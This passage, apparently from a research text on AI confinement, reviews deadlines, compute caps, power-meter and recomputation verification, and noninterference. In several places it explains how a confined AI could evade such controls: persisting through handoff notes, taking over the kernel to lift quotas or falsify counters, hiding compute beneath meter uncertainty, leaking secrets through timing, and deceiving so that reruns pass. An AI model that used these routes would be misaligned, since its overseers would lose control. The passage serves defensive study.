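Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects on different grounds. Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Fox argues that containment also depends on how a machine computes. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give an innocent answer, and anyone who read the memory before the erasure would learn the secret. This is an example of Lampson's storage channels. Another machine might give the same answers without ever writing the secret down. Rice's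 theorem doesn't apply to properties that can differ between machines with identical answers, so it doesn't prove that containment is undecidable. Fox still expects it to be undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always determine whether a machine is contained.

For confinement, the argument's most important weakness is that it allows unlimited running time. HaltHarm is a hard case only because P might run forever. If a supervisor stops every run after a billion steps, HaltHarm can do harm only if P finishes before then, which anyone can check by running P for a billion steps.

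### What a deadline changes

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what a deadline changes. A gatekeeper reads a program and decides whether it may run, and must support every decision with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Pérez-Acle replaces "harm" with a specified forbidden operation, called "opening the safe", which makes the problem easier than the real one because nobody has to define harm.

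| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret the program holds | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

Without a deadline, a gatekeeper can confirm that a program opens the safe by running it until it does, and the number of steps it took is the evidence. But a finite record cannot confirm the safety of every program that never opens the safe, because however long a program has run, its next step might open it.

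For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upward and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program will never open the safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is true. Pérez-Acle ran this program for up to a million steps and it never opened the safe, but that doesn't prove it wouldn't do so later. A similar program, which looks for a square number that is at least one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

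For the other two rules, evidence can't prove either that a program follows them or that it breaks them. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and a report that seems to have ended may only be slow. A program that has answered a million requests may hang on the next one, and a request that has waited a year may still get its answer.

Adding more rules to a checker doesn't let it certify every safe program. If a checker never certifies an unsafe program, somebody can write a program that searches for its own certificate from that checker and does something unsafe only if it finds one. Certifying this program would make it unsafe, so the checker can't certify it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but has no certificate. It is only slightly longer than the checker. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches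 a related result by measuring complexity. Every fixed verifier that makes no mistakes has a complexity threshold above which it cannot certify compliant systems. Hasan recommends that each system come with its own proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro also propose.

With a deadline of T steps, running the program on one known input for T steps shows whether it opens the safe in that time. If the input could be any string of L bits, there are 2 to the power of L cases, which is too many to try even for a short paragraph of text.

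Real computers have finite memory, so in principle these questions are decidable for them even without a deadline. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it hasn't opened the safe after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) describes the same kind of exhaustive search, over limited steps and states, as the foundation of bounded model checking, a standard verification method. But 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

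### The program that does the opposite

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can read a program and always predict correctly, much faster than the program runs, whether the program will open the safe before the deadline. The proof uses Turing's trick with a clock added.

Suppose the deadline is one million steps and the checker takes 1,000 steps to reach a verdict. Suppose also that running the checker inside another program takes ten steps for each of its own. An adversary writes this program:

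1. Reconstruct the program's own code, which a standard programming trick makes possible.
2. Run the checker on that code, with the deadline of one million steps, and do nothing visible in the meantime.
3. If the verdict is "permitted", open the safe. If it is "forbidden", stop quietly.

The checker returns its verdict after about 10,000 steps. If the verdict is "permitted", the safe opens long before the deadline, and if it is "forbidden", the safe never opens, so the checker is wrong in either case.

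A checker can be right about this program only if it is so slow that the program has no time left to act. The safe then stays shut until the deadline, so "permitted" is the correct verdict. The checker must take at least roughly 100,000 steps with the tenfold overhead, and nearly the whole million with no overhead. The minimum is always a fixed fraction of the deadline.

The adversary's program needs almost no extra code for a longer deadline, because it only has to store the number of steps allowed. Raising the limit from a million steps to a billion adds three digits to the program and multiplies the checker's minimum work by a thousand.

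Pérez-Acle also built such programs and ran them against eight checkers, with deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps and no overhead. The checker that ran the program for the full time allowed was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. One of those seven ran the program for half the time allowed. With a deadline of 1,024 steps, it gave its verdict after 513 steps, and the program opened the safe at step 515.

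Ordinary programs are much easier to judge. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest, with 24 instructions, an 8-step test run missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones and a 32-step run missed 0.2 percent. Runs of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. A short test would therefore probably be enough if programs arrived at random, but it is unreliable against a confined system that may be hostile, because such a system could write the one program in a million that defeats the test.

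A fast check is still possible if it leaves some cases undecided. The Linux kernel has such a check, called the verifier, for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the kernel. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

### Stopping a run without predicting it

A supervisor that counts steps and stops the program at a deadline does not need to predict what the program would do next. It can therefore stop a program designed to do the opposite of whatever is predicted. It can also stop a record-breaking machine that Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard prediction is. That machine has only six states, yet it runs for more than 10 to the power of 36,534 steps before it stops by itself. A supervisor with a limit of one billion steps would stop it at that limit, as it would any other program still running.

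*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) gives a short proof that a loop in which a language model writes successive drafts will end within a maximum number of rounds, even if an adversary wrote the drafts. The proof works because a counter stops the loop at that maximum unconditionally. If the stopping rule also required the draft to look finished, the model could influence when the loop ended.

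A time limit doesn't solve the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues posed, because they required the control program to allow every harmless run, and a supervisor with a deadline also stops harmless programs that need more time. Pérez-Acle argues that a gatekeeper seldom has to judge every program correctly. It needs a checkable set that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and it can reject the rest. For a confined system, this means losing some work, which seems reasonable.

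A more serious problem is that a deadline doesn't prevent quick harm. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small test language, where the forbidden action was opening a safe. Every program that opened the safe did so by step 6. No usable deadline would have stopped them in time, so something else has to block the forbidden action when a program attempts it. Pérez-Acle shows that running a program in a sandbox for T steps and blocking the forbidden action if it occurs takes about T steps. In the worst case, no check that is always right can be much faster.

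A layer like Moon and Varshney's does this blocking. The deadline adds protection by leaving the AI less time to find a flaw in the layer, guess a password or work through a long plan.

### Ways of bounding a run

#### Step counters

Step counters are already widely used. The Ethereum blockchain, for example, gives each transaction a budget, called gas, that limits its computation. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the general bound. If every step uses at least a minimum amount of a budget that is never replenished, the number of steps is at most the budget divided by that minimum. An agent with 100,000 tokens that uses at least 50 per step can take at most 2,000 steps. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) extends the argument to separate budgets for tokens and tool calls, as long as each step uses a fixed amount of at least one of them.

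These arguments fail if some steps don't count against the budget or if the budget can grow again. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a realistic way this growth can happen. Some agent systems let a failed task send work back to an earlier task, which then gets a fresh set of attempts. If each task has its own limit on such repairs, two tasks can send work back to each other forever without either reaching its limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a single repair limit for the whole system prevents this. With five tasks, three attempts per task and four repairs in total, there can be at most 15 × (4 + 1) = 75 attempts.

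The running code also has to enforce any declared limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six cases in their own work where they had declared a limit in a readable place but never enforced it. One of these limits was a premise of one of their mathematical propositions. They also enforce the spending limit during each attempt, because a system that checks only between attempts can overspend on a single long one.

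#### Hardware timers

Guaranteeing that a run ends by a set time requires a clock, because a step counter doesn't advance while a program waits for a disk or a network. A hardware timer counts down with each clock tick and, at zero, interrupts the processor and hands control to the supervisor. It works even if the program is stuck in a loop, and on a properly configured machine an ordinary program doesn't have permission to turn it off.

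Many small devices have a related circuit called a watchdog timer, which restarts the device unless the software keeps resetting the timer. This helps devices recover from crashes, but a confined AI could keep resetting the timer forever. A timer that enforces a deadline must run so that nothing the confined system does can affect it. An AI that took over the kernel could tamper with a timer that the kernel controls, so a separate device that cuts the power is safer.

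#### Worst-case execution time

Engineers who build flight controls or car brakes need to know in advance that their software will finish on time. They use worst-case execution time analysis, which calculates an upper limit on how long a program can take on a particular processor, for any input. The analysis maps the possible paths through the program, finds the maximum number of times each loop can repeat, estimates the slowest time for each stretch of code and adds up the times along the slowest path. If a loop repeats at most 100 times and each pass takes at most 40 clock cycles, the loop takes at most 4,000 cycles, or 4 microseconds at one billion cycles per second.

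This prediction works because the engineers write programs with known limits on every loop. It would be useless on a program that an adversary designed to resist analysis. In confinement, it is most useful for analyzing the supervisor. If the timer fires at one hour, the real deadline is one hour plus the supervisor's worst-case response time.

Running time is hard to estimate because a processor may take a few cycles to read a value from memory if a nearby cache holds it, and hundreds if none does. The analysis has to assume the slow case whenever it can't rule that case out, so its limits are often much higher than the times engineers measure.

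#### Languages in which every program ends

Designers can also choose a total language, which is a programming language in which no program runs forever. Total languages typically allow a loop only if the number of repetitions is fixed before it starts, and allow a function to call itself only on smaller inputs. Rocq, the proof assistant that checked Claude's proofs, applies similar rules to the functions people define in it. No checker has to solve the halting problem, because the language's rules exclude the programs for which it is difficult, though they also exclude some useful programs that would have ended.

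A guarantee that a program will end is much weaker than a deadline. A total language allows a program that starts with the number 1, doubles it 1,000 times, and then counts up to the result, which takes 2 to the power of 1,000 steps.

*λ_A* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents in a small formal language. An agent with a limit of n steps stops after at most n rounds, even if it never declares that it has finished. If each call to a language model costs at most one cent, 20 steps cost at most 20 cents. The proof assumes that every call to a model or a tool ends, which is a large assumption for an agent that can run its own code.

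### A token limit and the code it doesn't cover

A language model produces text one token at a time. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, with about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token. If a supervisor limits the run to 10,000 tokens, counting both the prompt and the reply, the total is at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations.

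The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the part of the computation that compares each token with the earlier ones. Attention takes more operations per token as the text gets longer. In a model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, it adds about 26 billion operations to the ten-thousandth token and fewer to every earlier one. The true total is therefore somewhat higher than the rule's estimate, but a limit on the length of the text also limits the operations attention adds.

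A chip that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the run in about 14 seconds. Writing text one token at a time is usually slower, because the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. A designer who wants a firm limit in seconds still needs a timer.

This bound holds for any text the model might write. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) explain that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input because it has a fixed number of layers that each do a fixed amount of work. They recommend building AI systems that always halt, since this makes questions about their behavior decidable, though answering them often still takes too much computation.

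A complete language model, by contrast, stops by itself only when it produces a special token that marks the end of the text. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so operators cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. But Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, that a program calling the model repeatedly can run forever even though every call ends. They suggest a global counter that also covers the outer loop.

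Even a global token counter does not count the computation done by code that an agent writes and runs. The Python program "while True: pass" loops forever without doing anything. Writing it takes fewer than ten tokens, or about a trillion operations in the example. On a processor that executes three billion instructions per second, the program would use more operations in six days than the entire 10,000-token run. A program that did something useful for the AI could run just as long without adding to the token count.

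Code run through tool calls needs its own time limit. If the supervisor allows 20 tool calls, one at a time, and stops each after 60 seconds, the tools can add at most 20 minutes to the run. This limit holds only if the supervisor also stops every other program the code has started, since a program can launch a copy of itself in the background and exit after one second.

Calls to other machines are harder to bound. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026), a design for agent workflows in banks and similar institutions, requires a limit on every loop, external call and wait. But a remote operation may continue on the other machine after the local timer expires. Unless the supervisor can also stop the remote work, the deadline limits only how long the local program waits. A confined system is easier to bound if it can't start work on other machines, which it could also use to get around a compute cap.

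### What outlasts the deadline

Anything the AI stores can carry its work past the deadline. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of each budget for a written handoff, so that somebody can continue the work when an agent runs out. This is sensible for an ordinary agent, but it would defeat the purpose of a deadline on a confined one, because a thousand one-hour runs that pass notes to each other amount to a thousand-hour run.

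Lampson's rule that a confined program keeps no memory between calls would prevent this. To enforce it, the supervisor has to erase files, caches and saved conversations after each run. A similar reset ends an episode, a self-contained run designed to give the AI no reason to care about what happens later. Erasing the machine isn't enough if its users keep notes, because an operator who pastes yesterday's answer into today's question carries that information into the new run.

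Other processes can also continue after the run ends. The AI may have scheduled a job for midnight, started a program on another computer or sent an email that somebody will act on next week. This is why Omohundro's list of limits also covers any computation the program starts. A supervisor can restart the confined machine and remove whatever is still running there, but can't recall an email already sent.

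Even if the supervisor stops every process and erases everything else, the answer remains, because producing it was the purpose of the run. The answer might be a plan that takes people years to carry out, or a program that someone then runs on an ordinary computer, without the supervisor or the deadline.

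## Limits on computing power

A deadline limits how long an AI runs but not how much it computes in that time. In one hour, a thousand processors can do roughly as much work as one processor does in a thousand hours. Designers can limit the amount of computation with a compute cap.

### Caps inside the machine

Hardware limits how much computing any program can do if it can't reach other machines. The program can't perform more operations than the number of chips, times each chip's top speed, times the length of the run. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, performs at most 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so one card can perform at most about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ in an hour.

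If the computer has more hardware than the AI should use, the operating system can enforce quotas. Linux, for example, can limit a group of programs to 8 gigabytes of memory, two processor cores and 50 processes. But the kernel is then part of the trusted base. An AI that took it over could lift the quotas, so removing the spare hardware is safer.

A memory quota also limits which models a program can run at a useful speed. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needs 140 gigabytes if each parameter is a 16-bit number, which is too much for an A100 with 80 gigabytes. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits shrinks the model to 70 gigabytes, which fits.

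Designers can limit energy too, with a battery or a small power supply, but they need to know the least energy an operation can take. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100 GPU, depending mostly on the number format. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power between 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a designer has to assume the higher figure.

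### Caps that an outsider can confirm

The people who run a machine can count its chips and set its quotas, but a regulator or a foreign government can't rely on their word alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an inspector's job into confirming that the declared work is what the operator says it is, and confirming that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centers. The second task is harder because the inspector has to show that something did not happen on machines that somebody else controls.

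Chips already count their own operations, but an operator who controls the chips can falsify the counts. Baker and colleagues think security features built into the chips could eventually give inspectors the most detailed view, if both sides could trust the suppliers. Devices outside the chips, such as network taps and power meters, are easier to add to existing data centers and to protect from tampering, but they reveal less. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around both kinds of check until researchers make substantial progress. In the meantime, they suggest relying more on people, for example through whistleblower programs.

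This matters for confinement even if no foreign government is involved. If a confined AI takes over its machine's software, it can falsify the usage counters, so its keepers, like treaty inspectors, can't rely on the computer's own records. They still have one advantage over an inspector, because they bought the chips and know how many there are.

### What a power meter can rule out

A power meter on the supply line is attractive because its readings don't pass through any chip or software that the operator controls. Every operation uses energy, so the total should indicate how much work the machine did. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much computation an operator could still hide. They assume nobody can tamper with the meter, and the inspector can confirm by other means that the declared work ran in the declared number format. They assume the operator controls everything else.

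The energy used per operation varies. On the A100, an operation on 32-bit numbers used 13.5 times as much energy as one on 8-bit numbers. The values of the numbers also changed the energy used by almost a factor of two, because arithmetic on zeros switches fewer transistors. A small number of operations that use a lot of energy can therefore produce the same reading as a larger number that use less energy each.

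Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't exclude, expressed as a share of the machine's capacity. Let M be the number of operations the machine could perform in the observation period if it ran at full speed in the declared format. Let D be the number of declared operations and X the number of hidden ones. β is then the largest possible X divided by M. Two limits determine β.

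The energy limit comes from comparing an honest operator with a cheating one. Suppose a declared operation costs between r_low and r_high, and the overhead (the energy for idling, cooling and so on) is between O_low and O_high. Honest work could use as much as

r_high × D + O_high,

so the inspector can't raise an alarm below that total. A cheater does the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low, and spends what is left on hidden operations at a cost of c each:

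r_low × D + c × X + O_low.

The cheater escapes notice if the second total is no larger than the first, which means that

X ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + (O_high − O_low)] / c.

More declared work gives more cover, because each declared operation adds to the uncertainty about the total.

The capacity limit follows from the fact that hidden work also needs time on the machine. If the declared work takes up a share h of the machine's capacity, where h = D/M, a share 1 − h of the period is free. The hidden work may use a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, so

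X ≤ (1 − h) × γ × M.

Kimpson and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that can perform 12 declared operations in the period. It performs 6 declared operations on 16-bit numbers, which take half the period. The hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which an A100 handles twice as fast, so 12 hidden operations fit into the other half. The number of hidden operations equals the number of declared operations the machine could perform in the whole period, so β is 1.

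Their measurements show that energy wouldn't prevent this. In one second, an A100 running at half its 16-bit capacity performs 156 trillion operations. These would use about 342 joules at 2.19 picojoules each, but only about 172 at 1.10 picojoules. The difference is 170 joules, and uncertainty about the overhead adds another 41, for a total of 211. Hidden 8-bit operations on zeros use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 211 joules is enough for about 414 trillion of them. Only 312 trillion fit into the free half-second, so the hidden work would reach the chip's capacity limit before the energy limit.

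As declared work fills more of the machine, the energy limit loosens and the capacity limit tightens. The two limits meet at 42 percent, where β reaches its worst case, 1.16. A power meter alone therefore can't rule out that the machine did more hidden work than its entire declared capacity.

This figure may be too high, because the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work may not all be able to use their minimum energy in the same run. To test how much work a cheater could hide, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of schedules that used the same total energy. The honest schedule did the declared work on numbers that take more energy to process. The cheating schedule did the same number of operations on numbers that take less, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. This hidden work took up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, while the formula allowed 0.72 for that declared share.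 The true worst case for this chip is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

Further checks and assumptions reduce β considerably:

| What the inspector can check or assume | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| Reads the meter and confirms the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also reruns the declared work at the same clock speed to measure its cost | 0.34 |
| Also assumes that the hidden work resembles one of two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
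| Also assumes that the card was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

The last figure is much less certain than the first. Rerunning the work helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, because the speed affects the voltage and therefore the energy each operation uses. Kimpson and colleagues say that no inspector can observe the clock speed today, though an antenna near the rack might eventually measure it. Without it, β stays at about 1. The third row also excludes the hidden operations that use the least energy, on the grounds that arithmetic on zeros computes nothing. This exclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a minimum energy for every useful computation. All the measurements come from A100s on one cluster, and the formula doesn't yet cover a building full of chips that share power and cooling.

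Even 0.059 allows a lot of computation. On one A100, it amounts to about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a day, enough for about 11 million tokens from the 70-billion-parameter model. A meter could help to show that nobody is secretly using a data center to train a large model, but it can't show that a confined AI did no thinking beyond what its keepers asked for.

As another defense, keepers could fill the machine's idle time with harmless calculations. If declared work fills the whole machine, the formula gives a capacity limit of zero, which leaves no room for anything else. But keepers would have to confirm that the calculations really ran.

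### Recomputing randomly chosen outputs

Hidden work is of little use to an operator who can't get the results out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 proposal, therefore aims to limit how much information undeclared work could send out, without having to establish whether any such work takes place. The operator's computers are isolated, and all their traffic passes through the inspector's device. For each message, the device records a cryptographic commitment, a short code that would no longer match if the operator later changed the message. Occasionally, the inspector picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

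Better predictions leave less room for a hidden message. If the permitted computation gives a token a probability of p, the token carries log₂(1/p) bits of information that the computation doesn't explain. A token predicted with certainty carries none, a token with a probability of one half carries one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten. Suppose an operator claims to be running a chatbot but also uses the chips to design a weapon. To get the design out, the operator would have to alter the chatbot's replies, using tokens that the chatbot was unlikely to produce.

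Reruns don't always match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently when the same work is grouped differently. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes checks that tolerate these differences and reduced the information that can leak to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum.

The operator will also want to keep its models and its customers' data private. The 2026 proposal offers three ways to do this. The operator can rerun the computation inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, the inspector can rerun it inside an enclosure that the operator controls, or the operator can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the same year, describes a system for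 existing data centers that also combines recorded traffic with random reruns. The system does not let confidential data leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form.

Random checks are likely to catch large leaks but can miss small ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for the network gateway that such a scheme needs. It calculates that if a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing the operator, however much traffic there is. But if only one of a million records is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding it.

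Recomputing only a sample of outputs is probably enough for a treaty inspector, because the results of a large secret project rarely fit into one message. It is less suitable for confining an AI, because a single answer might cause harm. If the AI gives only a few short answers, its keepers could recompute all of them.

Cankaya and colleagues also note that their gateway doesn't directly prevent hidden work, and that the remaining danger is a long hidden computation with a very short result. For example, a machine could spend a week secretly working out whether to answer yes or no. Recomputation helps if the permitted computation fully determines the answer, because the hidden work then can't change it. However, the permitted computation is the AI itself, so if the AI deceives people in its declared work, a rerun will reproduce the deception exactly and pass the check.

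### Does deception take more computing power?

According to an argument from an online forum discussion, an AI needs far more computing power to find a deceptive answer than an honest one. If the argument worked, it would solve this problem, because a cap on computing power could allow the honest answer and rule out the deceptive one.

Suppose people ask for a plan that achieves some goal, and one candidate plan in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) does so. An AI that tries candidates at random will need about 2⁴⁰ attempts to find one. Suppose also that one in 2²⁰ (about a million) of the successful plans secretly serves a purpose of the AI's own. To find one of those, the AI needs about 2⁶⁰ attempts. If each attempt takes one operation, an A100 GPU at full speed needs about 4 milliseconds for the first search and about an hour for the second, a difference that even a crude power meter could detect.

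A cap between these numbers would work well. With 2⁴² attempts, the AI would find four successful plans on average, and the chance that any of them was deceptive would be about 1 in 260,000. The argument is sound if the search is random.

But real searches are seldom random, and a deceptive answer may take hardly any extra work. Suppose the AI finds an honest program after 2⁴⁰ attempts and then looks for a small change that adds a back door. If one change in 2²⁰ works, the whole search takes 2⁴⁰ + 2²⁰ attempts, only a millionth more than the honest search. The forum argument multiplies the two numbers of attempts on the assumption that the AI starts from scratch each time, but they should be added if the AI can modify a program it has already found.

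Deception can even take less computation than honesty. If people ask which of several drugs is safest over 30 years, an honest answer may require an enormous amount of computation, while a plausible lie requires almost none. The forum argument assumes that a deceptive plan must meet the stated goal as well as a hidden one. That is true only if people can check whether the plan meets the stated goal. When they can't, the AI can skip the work of meeting it.

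The AI may also have done the search during training, before the cap applied. Training takes vastly more computation than any single run, and it determines which answers are likely, so a language model can answer without trying a trillion candidates. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 2⁴⁰ operations (about a trillion) produce only about eight tokens. If training produced a tendency to deceive, the model can deceive without searching for a deceptive answer during the run.

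Turning the argument into a proof would require proving a lower bound, meaning that no method can find a deceptive answer within the cap. Mathematicians can prove useful lower bounds for very few problems. Cryptography is the best practical case for the argument. There are 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit keys, so a cap of 2⁶⁰ attempts rules out trying them all. Even in cryptography, though, security depends on the belief that no much faster method exists.

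The forum discussion also proposed auditing what the AI computes, and keepers who can do that would learn more than they would from the total amount of computing power it uses. A cap alone still helps by limiting how many passwords the AI can guess, how many possible flaws in the containment layer it can test, and how many copies of itself it can run. A tight cap also prevents it from training a large successor. The computing power needed for these activities grows roughly in proportion to how much of them the AI does, which may not be true of deception.

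### The same cap two years later

A cap limits the number of operations but not what an AI can achieve with them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, after two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that used to require 36 times as many, or 3.6 × 10²⁵. To hold ability constant, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to about 2.8 × 10²² operations over those two years.

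Ho and colleagues reached this estimate by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training operations) + b,

where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The yearly saving is then e raised to the power of 0.297/0.168, or about 6. At a fixed level of computation, two years of this progress would raise capability by about 0.6 units, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

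The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. Across the three families, the yearly saving ranged from 1 to 50 times, so after two years a cap could allow anywhere from the same amount to 2,500 times as much.

More recent evidence suggests the rate has risen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well its pretrained models predict unseen text before any further training. Since early 2026, the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs may explain some of this, but if better algorithms explain much of it, the estimate of a sixfold yearly saving is now too low. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer operations.

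Tight caps may stay effective for longer than loose ones, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. At that scale, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 over the whole period, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or a little less than two per year. After two years at that rate, a cap of 10¹⁹ operations would allow only as much as about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations do now. However, most of the gain came from data, which people can prepare outside the capped machine.

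These figures are for training, but a confined run usually uses a model that is already trained, so the cost of getting answers from it matters more. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

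A falling price doesn't always mean fewer operations, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the posted prices of AI services fell much more slowly than the prices Epoch AI tracked, roughly halving each year after adjusting for quality. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models write far more tokens while they reason. An AI that reasons at length will reach a cap on computation sooner, but a designer has to assume that it will do the task with as little computation as possible. Epoch AI's figures are more relevant to that assumption because they track the cheapest way to do a task.

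A cap on computing power is weaker if it covers only part of an AI's development. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after their initial training but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. A cap on only the initial training would have treated the two models alike.

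This has already happened to a real threshold. Kimpson and colleagues mention a 2023 US executive order that temporarily required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some of the most capable models in the world. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so caps on it still matter.

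Unlike a legal threshold, a cap on a confined run isn't weakened by research done elsewhere, as long as the keepers never change the model. The AI can do more within the cap only if it finds a more efficient method by itself and keeps it from one run to the next. Erasing its memory after every run prevents it from keeping such a method. When the keepers install a newer model, they need to test what it can do within the old cap, and probably lower the cap.

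## Limits on communication

A deadline and a compute cap limit how much an AI can work out, but it may need only a moment to pass on a dangerous result. Limits on communication have to cover everything that leaves the machine and when it leaves. The strictest limit is noninterference, under which an observer sees exactly the same thing whatever secret the confined program holds.

### Comparing two runs

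Noninterference is a statement about pairs of runs. Start a system twice from the same state, except for a secret that one part of it holds. If an observer can't tell the two runs apart, the secret had no effect on anything the observer sees. With public input p and secrets s and t, the condition is

view(p, s) = view(p, t) for every p, s and t.

Rushby's first specification for the users of a shared machine was a condition of this kind.

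Suppose a program is given somebody's salary and prints "report ready" when it finishes. It runs once with a salary of 40,000 and once with a salary of 90,000. If it prints the same text both times, and does so for every other pair of salaries, the text reveals nothing about the salary. If it puts an extra space between the words when the salary is above 50,000, the two printouts differ and the program fails the test, even though either printout would look harmless by itself.

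The result depends on what counts as part of the view. *Violet* (2026), a logic for proving statements about information flow, includes time by having a program write a tick in a log at every time-consuming operation. Noninterference then requires that the secret not change the number of ticks. In one of its examples, a program does a time-consuming operation for every 1 in the binary form of a 64-bit secret, so it adds anywhere from 0 ticks (all zeros) to 64 (all ones). Anyone who could time the program precisely enough could count the ones, even if the program printed the same text each time.

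A confined AI holds the secret and may be trying to pass it on. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, distinguish such deliberate leaks from side channels, through which an innocent program leaks information by accident. They design for the worst case, in which an insider cooperates with the receiver. Complete noninterference would also prevent the AI from answering questions, so a practical policy lists the information flows it permits and forbids the rest.

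Moon and Varshney proved that a simple model was safe and that the code did only what the model allowed. Buckley and colleagues explain why this method can fail for secrets. Suppose the specification of a random-number generator lets it return any integer. An implementation that always returns a secret number meets this specification, because the specification allows each individual run. The leak appears only when somebody compares runs with different secrets. The developers of the seL4 kernel avoided this problem by writing a specification that fully determines everything an observer can see.

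### What the seL4 proof covers

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C code in the kernel. Their proof treats the machine as a set of partitions, each with its own memory and programs, and a policy that lists which partitions may send information to which. For example, the policy may let partition 1 send information to partition 2 but not the reverse. The proof assumes that the programs in all partitions are malicious, work together, and know the code and configuration of the whole system. Even so, they can't use anything the kernel stores to send information against the policy, which rules out Lampson's storage channels. A partition can hold an entire Linux system, so it could also hold the ordinary software around an AI.

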